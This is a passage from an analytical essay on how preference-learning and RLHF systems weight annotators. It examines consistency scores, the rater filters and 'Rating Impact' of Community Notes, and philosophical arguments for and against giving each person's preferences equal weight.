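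Agreeing with one's own old statement is an easy test, and nearly half the participants edited theirs when given the chance. In a harder test, participants compared first responses from four models. They chose the model adapted to their own 2023 ratings 31.8% of the time and the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time. The difference was borderline statistically significant, so the old ratings seem to have contained only a little information about how each person differed from the others.

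A score can also change while the preference behind it stays the same. PRISM participants rated several responses at once. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews evidence that people judge options differently side by side than alone. A response might get 90 next to weak alternatives and 60 next to strong ones. Because the slider hid the number, participants also had no way to reproduce an earlier score exactly. Someone who rates two responses 60 and 80 in one session and 30 and 50 in another has lowered both scores by 30 points but still prefers the same response.

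Unfamiliar language may also cause inconsistency. Someone who is reading in a second language, or who doesn't know what a "boron control system" is, may understand two versions of the same request differently. PluriHarms did not test first language as a predictor of inconsistency, so its results don't show whether a filter would remove more non-native speakers.

### How many repeats a fair test needs

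Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even at 8%, someone would have to rate nearly 190 items to reach 15 repeats. PRISM participants rated about 46 responses each on average, which would give them two to four repeats. Even with 15 repeats, the standard error is 12 percentage points for someone who repeats her answer 70% of the time. Low-activity users would therefore have either no consistency score or one that depended largely on luck.

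A high consistency score doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer either. Someone who gives every response the same rating without reading it gets a perfect score. Two annotators can also be perfectly consistent while answering different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Detecting this difference requires other methods, such as interviews.

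Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. They suggest multiplying each annotator's training loss by a reliability score, which would discount even the most settled preferences of an annotator with a low score. They also suggest more targeted changes, such as leaving greetings out of preference data, offering an "unsure" option and revising items whose ratings change with the wording. A developer could make all of these changes without reducing the weight of anyone's other answers.

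## How people respond to being discounted: Community Notes

The methods described so far treat people's answers as fixed and estimate how reliable they are. But people can learn how a system scores them, and if disagreeing counts against them, they may change their answers, avoid contested questions or leave. The data will then no longer show what they wanted. Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) is a good place to look for this because X publishes both the algorithm and the data. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

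### How the system picks notes

The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Twitter's researchers wanted notes that people of different political views would find helpful, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. Their solution, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, adapts the matrix factorization that recommender systems use. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" in later versions. The model predicts each rating as

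μ + h + i + f · g.

Here μ is the overall mean, and h, the rater's intercept, measures how lenient she is. The note's intercept, i, measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoint. The rater's factor f and the note's factor g are positions on one viewpoint scale, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. When f and g have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating, so approval from like-minded raters does little to raise i. X shows a note if i reaches about 0.40.

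The usual penalty on large numbers is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts, the model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible.

Suppose 80 raters have a factor of +0.5, 20 have a factor of −0.5, and all are equally lenient. Let μ be 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained from the real data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. With the raters' factors and leniency held fixed, the note's intercept is as follows.

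| Who rates the note "helpful" | Share of ratings that are "helpful" | Note's intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the 80, none of the 20 | 80% | 0.31 | No |
| All of the 80; the 20 don't rate it | 100% | 0.35 | No |
| All of the 80 and 5 of the 20 | 85% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 70% of each group | 70% | 0.43 | Yes |

A note with 70% support from both groups scores higher than one with 80% support from only one of them. The minority also has more influence per person. If one of its 20 members switches from "not helpful" to "helpful", the intercept rises by 0.019, compared with 0.006 for one of the 80 people in the majority. In a pooled reward model, the two people would have nearly the same influence.

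This protection covers only the division that the single factor captures. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor and found that it added little explanatory power. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) confirms that X still uses a single factor. A group that differs from the rest in some other way, such as age or language, gets no extra influence when it disagrees.

People who have given few ratings may also lose some of the protection. If the penalty applies once per rater, it shrinks their estimated viewpoints towards zero. If the estimate for one of the 20 shrank to zero, she would lose about a third of her influence on the note, because her approval would no longer count as support from the other side. The same shrinkage would give one of the 80 more influence. Selvam and colleagues instead write the penalty as applying once per rating, in which case the shrinkage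 doesn't depend on how many ratings a person has given.

### The agreement filter

The Birdwatch algorithm also excludes many people altogether. It first drops raters with fewer than ten ratings, counting only ratings on notes that have at least five ratings. In the pilot data, this cut the number of raters from 7,544 to 3,261, although those who remained had supplied 77% of the ratings.

The algorithm then gives each note a provisional label and checks how often each rater's early ratings matched these labels. The final calculation drops all ratings from anyone who matched less than 66% of the time and from people whose own notes did badly. These filters removed roughly half of both raters and ratings. If that means half of the 3,261 raters, only about a fifth of the people who had rated notes still had their ratings counted.

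A rater could get a score from a single early rating, so luck affected who passed the test. A rater who matches the labels 80% of the time has a 36% chance of failing if the test uses two of her ratings, 12% if it uses ten and 3% if it uses thirty.

This filter penalizes minority raters less than a Dawid–Skene score that starts from a majority vote. Notes that only one side likes usually get neither label, so a minority rater who rejects them isn't penalized. Selvam and colleagues report that 88% of the 1.85 million notes in their January 2025 data still needed more ratings. But a "helpful" label doesn't require most of the minority to agree. In the table, 5 of the 20 minority raters are enough to get the note shown, and the filter then treats the other 15 as mistaken.

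The filter seems to have stayed in use. Community Notes' later guide, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, keeps the ten-rating minimum and the 0.66 threshold, and adds a penalty for rating abusive notes "helpful". A copy of the scoring code from August 2025 still removes raters who agree too rarely with the outcome.

### Rating Impact and strategic conformity

In September 2022, Twitter gave contributors a more direct reason to agree. It announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes only after raising it to five. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating is the opposite. Anyone in the programme can still rate notes. The score remains in use, according to *From Birdwatch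 to Community Notes* (2026).

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this leads to strategic conformity, in which people rate notes the way they expect the system to judge them. In their model, a person's rating is

ρ × her own opinion + (1 − ρ) × the outcome she expects,

where ρ is lower for more controversial notes. Someone who privately gives a note 0.2 but expects an outcome of 0.9 would report 0.41 if ρ is 0.7, and 0.69 if ρ is 0.3. The team proves that conformity biases the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes, however many ratings the system collects. The model also places people with mild minority views on the majority's side.

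If this happens, the system can lose people's preferences even if it counts every rating in full, because people never recorded them. A developer can't restore these preferences the way they could restore answers that a filter deleted.

The team looked for conformity by rebuilding everyone's factors week by week from the public data and comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
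|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match (f · g) and rating, for 1,202 continuing users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

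There were fewer raters on the minority side, those who remained were closer to the centre, and viewpoint predicted ratings less well. Controversial posts' success rate in getting helpful notes doubled, while the rate for other posts tripled. Twitter had relaxed the definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which raised both rates.

The team also followed 1,052 people who had been active before October. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's. Their total number of ratings did not fall, so they seem to have moved to safer subjects.

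### Was Rating Impact the cause?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Rating Impact from the effects of other changes at the time. When Twitter announced the score, it also said it would admit more contributors and show notes to more people. Notes became visible throughout the United States in early October, Elon Musk bought the company later that month, the midterm elections were in November, and notes became visible worldwide in December. These events could have changed who rated notes, which posts they saw and how they felt about the platform.

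The timing also complicates the before-and-after comparison. The requirement to earn a score of five applied only to new contributors until December, when Twitter extended it to everyone, as Weatherbed (2022) reported in *Twitter won't let you write your own Community Notes right away*. The 1,202 continuing users had joined before October, and their data end on 1 January, so for most of the "after" period they didn't need the score to write notes. They may have expected the rule to apply to them eventually, or worried about losing the right to write if their notes did badly. But the agreement filter already gave them some reason to conform before October.

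The minority shrank between October and January. The users who joined in that period would alone have made it larger, because about half of them were on the minority side. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that earlier users moved towards the majority by an average of 0.049 over those months, while new users hardly moved. They interpret this as earlier users adapting to the policy. But the new users were the ones who had to earn a score from the start, so if the score pushed people towards the majority, it is odd that about half of them stayed on the minority side.

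New users could still have affected the measurements. A factor is a user's estimated viewpoint relative to everyone else's, so an influx of new users can shift it even if she rates as before. The size of the shift also depends on the version of the algorithm. The share of earlier users on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 version, but by only 3.0 points with part of the 2025 version.

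Noisier estimates might explain much of the drop in correlation. A large influx of new raters and unfamiliar notes would make everyone's factors less accurate and so weaken the correlation. The model's error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76% after October. Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as another sign of strategic rating, but if people were all trying to match the same outcome, one might expect their ratings to become easier to predict. A shift towards less partisan notes would also weaken the correlation. The correlation includes majority raters too, so its fall doesn't show that minority raters in particular conformed.

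The change in minority raters' choice of topics is better evidence, because it compares two groups over the same weeks. Anything that affected both equally, such as a busy news month, cancels out. But a politically charged change of ownership may well have affected the two groups differently. The classification of topics is also debatable, since the team counted the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as not. However, the team found the same overall shift away from controversial notes when it classified them in other ways.

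A stronger test would compare old and new contributors around the December extension, when the writing requirement changed for only one group. The data so far are consistent with strategic conformity but don't show how much of the change Rating Impact caused.

#### Disagreeing when it is safe

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their "helpful" status. After a note appeared, raters whose views resembled the writer's added more positive ratings, and those with opposing views added more negative ones. Simulations in the paper suggest that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the loss of "helpful" status.

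According to Twitter's description of Rating Impact, only ratings made before a note has a status affect the score. Later ratings still help decide whether the note stays up. Dissenters who wait for the note to appear can therefore disagree with full influence and without risking their score, so strategic raters might well hold back until then. But once a note is displayed, many more people see it, including the author's supporters, and that alone could explain the surge.

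### Weighting people by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters without asking whether they agree with the outcome. Their method first fits the usual model and calculates each rating's residual, the difference between the actual rating and the model's prediction. It then fits the model again, giving each person's ratings a weight of

1/(variance of her residuals).

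If one person's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and another's 0.4, the first gets four times the weight. Someone who consistently rejects the majority's notes can keep a high weight, because the model predicts those rejections from its estimate of her viewpoint. In the earlier example of five annotators, Dawid–Skene gave a weight of zero to the person who always wanted detail. This method would give her as much weight as the others if the factor captured their disagreement about length.

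The method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. This difference suggests that most of the gain came on ratings the model already predicted fairly well. The tests did not measure whether minority raters gained influence or whether better notes appeared.

An atypical user would still lose weight. Suppose most raters divide along party lines, but one mainly cares whether a note cites original documents. The single factor can't represent her standard, so her residuals are large and the method treats her as unreliable. Someone who approves every note from their own side without reading it is easy to predict and gets a high weight. People who are unsure about difficult notes would also lose weight, much as they do under a consistency score.

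Low-activity users don't do much better than before. The tests kept the ten-rating minimum, and a variance estimated from ten ratings is so imprecise that luck could give one rater several times the weight of another who is equally careful.

People would no longer have an incentive to match the consensus, but those who wanted influence would have a new reason to be predictable. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates in the long run if everyone reports honestly, but they leave open how the weights would affect people's behaviour.

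### Why platforms filter at all

X has good reason to distrust some raters. Anyone who meets the entry requirements can take part, notes affect what millions of people believe, and some participants want to keep accurate notes off their own side's posts. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by a supermajority vote made them 22% less likely. The experiment tested whole algorithms, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, but it does show that notes have a benefit that bad-faith raters could undermine.

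Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on data from 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked down notes they thought were helpful. The filter removed most of these raters when they were rare. When they made up about 12% of raters and marked down every note they thought was helpful, they shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter, and the system stopped publishing any of the helpful notes.

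A coordinated group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them. When raters were polarised and mostly rated one side's notes, a group as small as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes.

These results support having some defence against hostile raters, but they also show that agreement is a poor measure of good faith. The filter catches a hostile group only while the group is small, and a sincere minority is equally exposed to the filter then. Once the hostile group is large enough to change the labels, honest raters appear unreliable.

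Requiring agreement across viewpoints is also a weak defence against people who understand the system. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied accounts that pretend to hold different views and then support the same note. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of them above the core model's threshold. Weighting by predictability might make this worse, since accounts that play a role consistently would look reliable.

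To protect against this kind of manipulation, X has since added checks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it collects more ratings before showing some notes. These measures target coordination rather than disagreement, so they are less likely to harm a lone dissenter. However, a community whose members sincerely share the same tastes could still look coordinated.

### When people leave

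People who get poor results can also stop taking part, even if the system never discounted their answers. Suppose the 80 people who want short replies and the 20 who want detailed ones use a chatbot that gives each kind of reply in proportion to the share of current users who want it. Each month, a fifth of the people who get the wrong kind of reply leave, and the developer retrains the model on those who remain.

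In the first month, 16% of the minority leave, compared with 4% of the majority. The model then gives detailed replies less often, so a larger share of the remaining minority leaves the next month. After ten months, there are about 63 people who want short replies and 3 who want detailed ones. The minority's share has fallen from 20% to 4%, and the reward gap has risen from 1.39 to about 3.1, although every comparison had the same weight throughout. New users could slow or reverse the decline if enough of them wanted detail.

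Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this loop in a 2018 paper, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They showed that training for the best average result can make an initially fair system unfair, because badly served groups leave and supply less data. They proposed limiting how badly the system can serve any group above a certain size, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

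New Community Notes writers have become less likely to stay, but it isn't clear that those leaving are mainly writers with minority viewpoints. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. They cite research showing that writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Most notes never appear, whatever the writer's viewpoint, so testing Hashimoto's prediction would require breaking these figures down by viewpoint.

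The minority raters in the 2022 data changed which topics they rated but did not rate less overall. That suggests that they withdrew from particular questions, which a developer who monitors only the number of active users would miss. The figures for the 1,202 continuing users don't cover people who left, because they include only users active both before and after October. Asking people more questions, the usual remedy for missing data, doesn't help once they have left.

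## Arguments for and against equal weight

People who stop answering may still have to use a system that learned from those who stayed. Whether their loss of weight wrongs them depends on whether they had a claim to equal weight in the first place. The argument that they did has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The learned reward settles how a shared system treats many people.
2. Those people have equal claims on how it treats them.
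3. The amount and clarity of the data about someone don't change her claim.
4. So they should not change how much her preferences count.

A developer can accept that people deserve equal weight and still treat two careless clicks as a poor guide to what someone wants, because the principle applies to people rather than to the evidence about their preferences.

### Where the principle comes from

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) credits Jeremy Bentham with the phrase "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Bentham meant it as a rule about happiness, and democratic theorists apply the same idea to power. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy, and quotes Robert Dahl's judgement that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth".

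Kenneth May formalized the idea of equal weight in 1952. He proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result, treats both options alike, responds to added support, and is anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives this as an early example of a proof that a few conditions single out one voting rule.

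Whether pooling is anonymous depends on what counts as a ballot. In the earlier example, 40 people made ten comparisons each in favour of A and 60 people made two each in favour of B. If one of the 40 and one of the 60 exchange preferences but keep making the same number of comparisons, A's lead falls from log(400/120), or 1.20, to log(392/128), or 1.12, so it matters who holds which preference. But if the two exchange their whole records, including the number of answers, nothing changes. May's voters have one ballot each, so the theorem doesn't determine which exchange is relevant. Only the third premise, that the amount of data is irrelevant to someone's claim, rules out pooling.

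John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns people's welfare rather than their votes. It shows that if each person's preferences and society's both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal weights also require a common scale for comparing people's utilities and the assumption that the sum should treat people symmetrically. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi when they take the population's average utility as the target for training language models.

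Counting each person's vote equally can favor a different reply than adding up everyone's gains and losses. In one example, 80 people preferred a short reply by one unit and 20 preferred a detailed one by five. The short reply won the vote, although the detailed one was better on average. Aouad and colleagues show that the harm has no upper limit. If 70% of people gain one unit from a reply and the other 30% lose a thousand units each, the reply still wins 51% of comparisons. They also prove that the option most people choose has the highest average utility if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a reply more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. When a minority cares much more than the majority, a developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to people's votes or to their gains and losses.

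### Are annotators a constituency?

One objection to equal weight is that developers hire annotators to apply a standard, not to vote. An exam board hires markers in the same way, and a marker who keeps departing from the mark scheme has no right to have her marks stand. OpenAI's InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with its own labels as a soft cut-off when it chose annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that annotators have authority of their own only if they form a random or representative group and the developer consents to be bound by their answers. The 53 workers who supplied the summarisation comparisons were neither a random nor a representative group.

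This is a good answer to an annotator who demands equal weight because she did the work, but not to users, whose treatment depends on the learned reward regardless of the annotators' contracts. Giving users equal weight often requires weighting annotators unequally. In the earlier case where people over 60 were a third of the public but a tenth of the annotators, each older annotator would have to count 4.5 times as much as each younger one.

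A developer might reply that the company owns the system and so may decide how it behaves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* accepts this for some questions, such as a chatbot's tone, which it considers largely the developer's business. But it argues that the public should have a say in whether the system takes sides in political controversies. Tone is similar to a newspaper's house style, which readers don't vote on, because those who dislike it can buy another paper.

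The value of the freedom to leave depends on the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that it can replace a say only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in detail. A chatbot's tone may meet these conditions, but its policy on medical questions probably doesn't, since people need different things from it and a user who leaves doesn't tell the developer what she needed. Leaving also achieves little if rival systems learned from similar annotators. The argument for equal weight is therefore strongest for systems that people can't easily replace and for questions that a company has no special right to settle.

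### Should weight follow stakes?

Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, reject equal power as a general rule. They think each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much the options affect her interests. They define interests by how well her life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give her a greater stake. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. But if a whole country voted on a matter that affected only one area, the people living in that area would have almost no control over their own affairs, despite having equal votes.

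They support this with a short proof. Let uᵢ(x) be how well off person i is under option x. Give her vote between x and y a weight of

|uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)|,

and suppose she votes for whichever option is better for her. The weighted votes for x minus those for y then equal the sum of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) over everyone, so the option with the higher total always wins. With 80 people who have one unit at stake and 20 who have five, the short reply gets 80 × 1 = 80 votes and the detailed one gets 20 × 5 = 100, so the detailed one wins. (A variant of the weights gives priority to people who are badly off.)

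The fact that some people have more at stake is a good objection to giving everyone one equal comparison, but it supports equal weight in Harsanyi's sum. If utility measures interests, weighting votes by stakes is the same procedure as adding up everyone's utility with equal weights. A person with more at stake has more influence on the result because the options differ more for her, while a unit of benefit to her still counts the same as a unit to anyone else.

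A defender of pooling could argue that heavy users should perhaps count for more, because someone who uses an assistant twenty times a day has to live with twenty times as many of its replies as someone who uses it once a day. This argument has some merit for recommender logs, where activity partly reflects how much people rely on a service. But it supports weighting people by use, not by their number of recorded comparisons, which for a paid annotator mostly reflects hours worked. Low use can also result from bad service. Someone whose questions the assistant answers badly may use it only once a month and have the most to gain from a better one.

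Stakes are also hard to measure. The proof requires a separate weight for each pair of options, because someone may have a large stake in whether a reply is accurate and none in whether it uses bullet points. Ordinary comparison data doesn't include these stakes. If developers asked people how much was at stake, some would exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that voters have no reason to vote dishonestly once the weights are fixed, but this doesn't help developers set the weights. They offer the principle as a guideline, not an exact formula. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, think this way of weighting votes is open to serious objections and defend a different kind of proportionality. A developer who knows nothing about stakes has no basis for unequal weights, so equal weight is a reasonable default.

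### Should better judges count for more?

The best-known argument for giving everyone equal weight is about accuracy. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each person independently has the same chance of getting it right, above one half. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the chance of the majority being wrong then shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

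But the same reasoning favours unequal weight once some people are better judges than others. *Are Two Better than One* credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) with showing that the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the weight that Dawid–Skene uses. This weight follows from Bayes' rule. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weighted votes. In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich extends the result to other kinds of input, such as each person's confidence.

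With three judges, an expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and two others who are each right 80% of the time have weights of 1.39. The two together can't outweigh the expert, so the best rule is to follow her judgment. She is right 95% of the time, while a majority of the three is right 94.4% of the time. If the other two were each right 82% of the time, majority rule would be slightly better than relying on her alone.

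#### When there is no right answer

All of this depends on p, the probability of being right, which has meaning only if there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this answer must exist independently of who is in the group and how it decides. Whether a reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine has such an answer, but judgements of taste may not, and the 20 people who want detailed replies rather than short ones are not making a mistake.

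People can still misreport their own tastes, for example by clicking carelessly, and a developer can allow for that without assuming a shared right answer. Suppose that each person picks the reply she actually prefers with probability p, that either preference is equally likely beforehand, and that one person's taste reveals nothing about another's. If she picks the short reply, giving it to her will please her with probability p and disappoint her with probability 1 − p. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible should therefore weight her answer by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

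| Chance that a person's answer is accurate | Weight if everyone is judging the same fact | Weight if each person is reporting her own taste |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |

An excellent judge can outvote a crowd on a question of fact, because the weight on her answer has no upper limit, but on a question of taste she counts as one person at most. A careless person's answer on a question of taste gets less than full weight only because the developer knows less about what she wants. If she answers again and picks the same reply, the developer should give her answers more weight.

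#### Comparisons that mix fact and taste

Most comparisons of chatbot replies involve both factual accuracy and taste. Suppose a pharmacist and four people with no medical training compare a short reply about a medicine with a detailed one. The pharmacist is right about dosage 95% of the time and the others 60%. She spots a wrong dose in the short reply, but the others think the dose is fine. She also happens to like detail, while the others like short replies.

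If all five pick the better reply and their choices count equally, the short reply wins four to one, even though it gives the wrong dose. Weighting each person's choice by medical competence gives the pharmacist 2.94 votes and the other four 1.62 combined, so the detailed reply wins. But her preference for detail then also counts about seven times as much as anyone else's, although a pharmacist has no special knowledge of how long a reply should be.

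*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each in its own way. In this example, the developer could ask whether either reply contains an error and, separately, which length people would prefer if both were accurate. Weighting answers to the first question by competence puts the odds that the dose is wrong at almost four to one, while weighting answers to the second equally shows that people prefer the short reply by four to one. The best reply is therefore a short one with the dose corrected, which the developer would not have found by weighting the single comparison either way.

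Asking about accuracy and length separately doesn't settle how much each should count when a system can't provide both. That depends on values, so competence in pharmacy doesn't settle it either. Annotators who make a single overall comparison already make this trade-off, but their answers don't show how. Vague instructions make the answers even harder to interpret. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that they could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own.

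### Epistocracy and its critics

Some philosophers would give competent people more power over public decisions, an arrangement called epistocracy. Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that citizens have a right to competent government, and that high-stakes decisions by ignorant voters violate that right. Brennan has defended a scheme in which everyone votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how the public, with the same mix of backgrounds, would have voted if it had been well informed.

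Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider Mill's scheme unacceptable because knowing how to reach a goal doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Nor does someone with that knowledge necessarily understand those interests or want to advance them. They don't object to experts gaining power through persuasion, because that power depends on the judgement of the people persuaded. Annotation could work the same way. The developer could show the pharmacist's note about the dose to the other four and let them choose again, instead of giving her more votes.

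David Estlund's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is that even if some people are better judges than others, no one can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People who lose their say are entitled to a good reason for being ruled by others, and a disputed measure of competence isn't good enough. Reliability scores based on agreement with the majority fall far short of this standard, because they can't distinguish a careless person from a sincere dissenter.

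Competence also varies from question to question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm a group. It draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social positions affect what they can know. An annotator with a low overall score may be the only one in the pool who can see why a reply is dangerous for people like her.

Brennan could answer that other people have a complaint too, such as a user who takes the wrong dose because four confident amateurs outvoted a pharmacist. That is a good reason to use competence weights on questions of fact, where test questions with known answers can show who is reliable, but not on questions about what people want. For differences in moral competence, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a publicly defensible threshold, such as a minimum voting age, with equal treatment for everyone above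 it. A developer could likewise remove people who fail basic attention checks and count everyone else equally.

### Do people who contribute more deserve more?

One defence of pooling is that people who supply most of the data have earned their extra influence. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) make a related argument about recommender systems in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*. Under their proposed "Contribution-Performance Fairness", users who contribute similar amounts to training should get similarly good recommendations, and groups that contribute more should do at least as well on average as groups that contribute less. They argue that people can change how much they contribute, unlike their race or gender, and that holding back heavy contributors for the sake of equality would discourage them from contributing.

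One model that supports the incentive argument has identical users who each decide how much data to supply, at a cost to themselves. If everyone gets an equal share of the benefit, each user gains little from her own effort. If benefits are proportional to contributions, she has a stronger reason to contribute, and accuracy rises. For example, suppose there are 100 users, accuracy grows with the square root of the total data, and each user's cost grows with the square of what she supplies. Proportional benefits then lead each user to supply about 34 times as much data, which makes the system nearly six times as accurate. Each user's benefit after costs is almost three times as large.

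The result depends on the users being identical. If each contribution takes one user four times as much effort as it takes the others, perhaps because she has to write in a second language, she will supply about a quarter as much as they do and get a quarter of the benefit. The incentive gives her a reason to contribute, but it also rewards the others for finding it easier.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that people may supply little data because they are new, lack access or want privacy. They write that low contribution should not push anyone's service below a reasonable quality floor, but their training loss contains no such floor. One term penalises the system when a group with a higher contribution score gets worse predictions than the group just below it. Training can reduce this penalty either by improving predictions for the first group or by making them worse for the second, and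 only the ordinary accuracy term discourages the latter. The experiments leave out everyone with fewer than ten interactions, so they don't show how the method treats the people who most need a floor.

The score favours typical users. It gives equal weight to how much data a user supplies, how well an early version of the model fits that data, and how strongly the data push the model to change. Suppose the model gives a typical user's choices an 80% chance and an atypical user's a 40% chance. Their average losses are 0.22 and 0.92, so the typical user gets more credit for fit, even though her data can add little to what the model has already learned. The third component partly offsets this bias, because badly predicted choices usually push the model to change more. The experiments don't test the components separately, so it is unclear how much of the bias remains.

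In practice, the method had only a modest effect. On the smaller of two MovieLens datasets, the rank correlation between a group's contribution and the quality of its recommendations was between −0.31 and −0.03 for three ordinary recommenders. With the new method it was between −0.01 and 0.16, and accuracy was 2% to 5% lower.

Even a better version of this proposal would justify only better service for contributors, not more influence over the service other people get. A pooled reward model can't serve contributors better without also giving them that influence. A developer that wants to thank people for their work can pay them instead.

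### Should unclear preferences count for less?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed giving less weight to people whose wishes are self-contradictory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI system should start from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. It calls a wish "muddled" if the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. It uses "spread" for wishes that are hard to predict.

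Under Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement between people is weaker if their wishes are muddled or spread, and muddled opposition counts for less than clear opposition. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Each person in the smaller group would then count at least six times as much as each person in the larger one. But the two preferences differ in both strength and muddle, so the example doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference in weight.

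Yudkowsky was less committed to this discount than the example suggests. Before finishing the text, he moved these rules from the system's starting design to a list of things that people might later choose for themselves. The muddle he means is also what would remain after someone had learned more and thought harder. An annotator who gives the same reply two different scores may not be muddled in this sense, since a little thought might resolve the conflict. Yudkowsky also denies that the programmers deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

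Preference learning may not need a special rule for muddled wishes. If someone will be about equally dissatisfied with or without a banana, the difference between the two options is close to zero for her, so she has little effect on Harsanyi's sum of utilities even with full weight. This argument doesn't extend to a developer's uncertainty about what someone wants, because that uncertainty is not evidence of how much she wants it.

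#### Weak preferences and weakly known ones

A system can easily treat the two alike, because both can produce the same number. Suppose people rate how much better one reply is than another, the population average is 0, and the standard deviation between people is 1. As in the earlier shrinkage example, a person's own answers get half the weight once she has given eight. One user has given 100 answers that average 0.43, and another has given two that average 2. The estimate for both is 0.40. The first user has a mild preference, which 100 answers are enough to establish. The second may have a strong one, but two answers are too few to be sure.

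Using 0.40 for both users is reasonable if the system has to choose now and the population average is a fair guess for people like the second user, but penalising her again for uncertainty is not. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.27 for the first user and 0.89 for the second. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the first user's score to 0.13 and the second's to −0.49, so the system would treat a reply she probably likes as one she dislikes.

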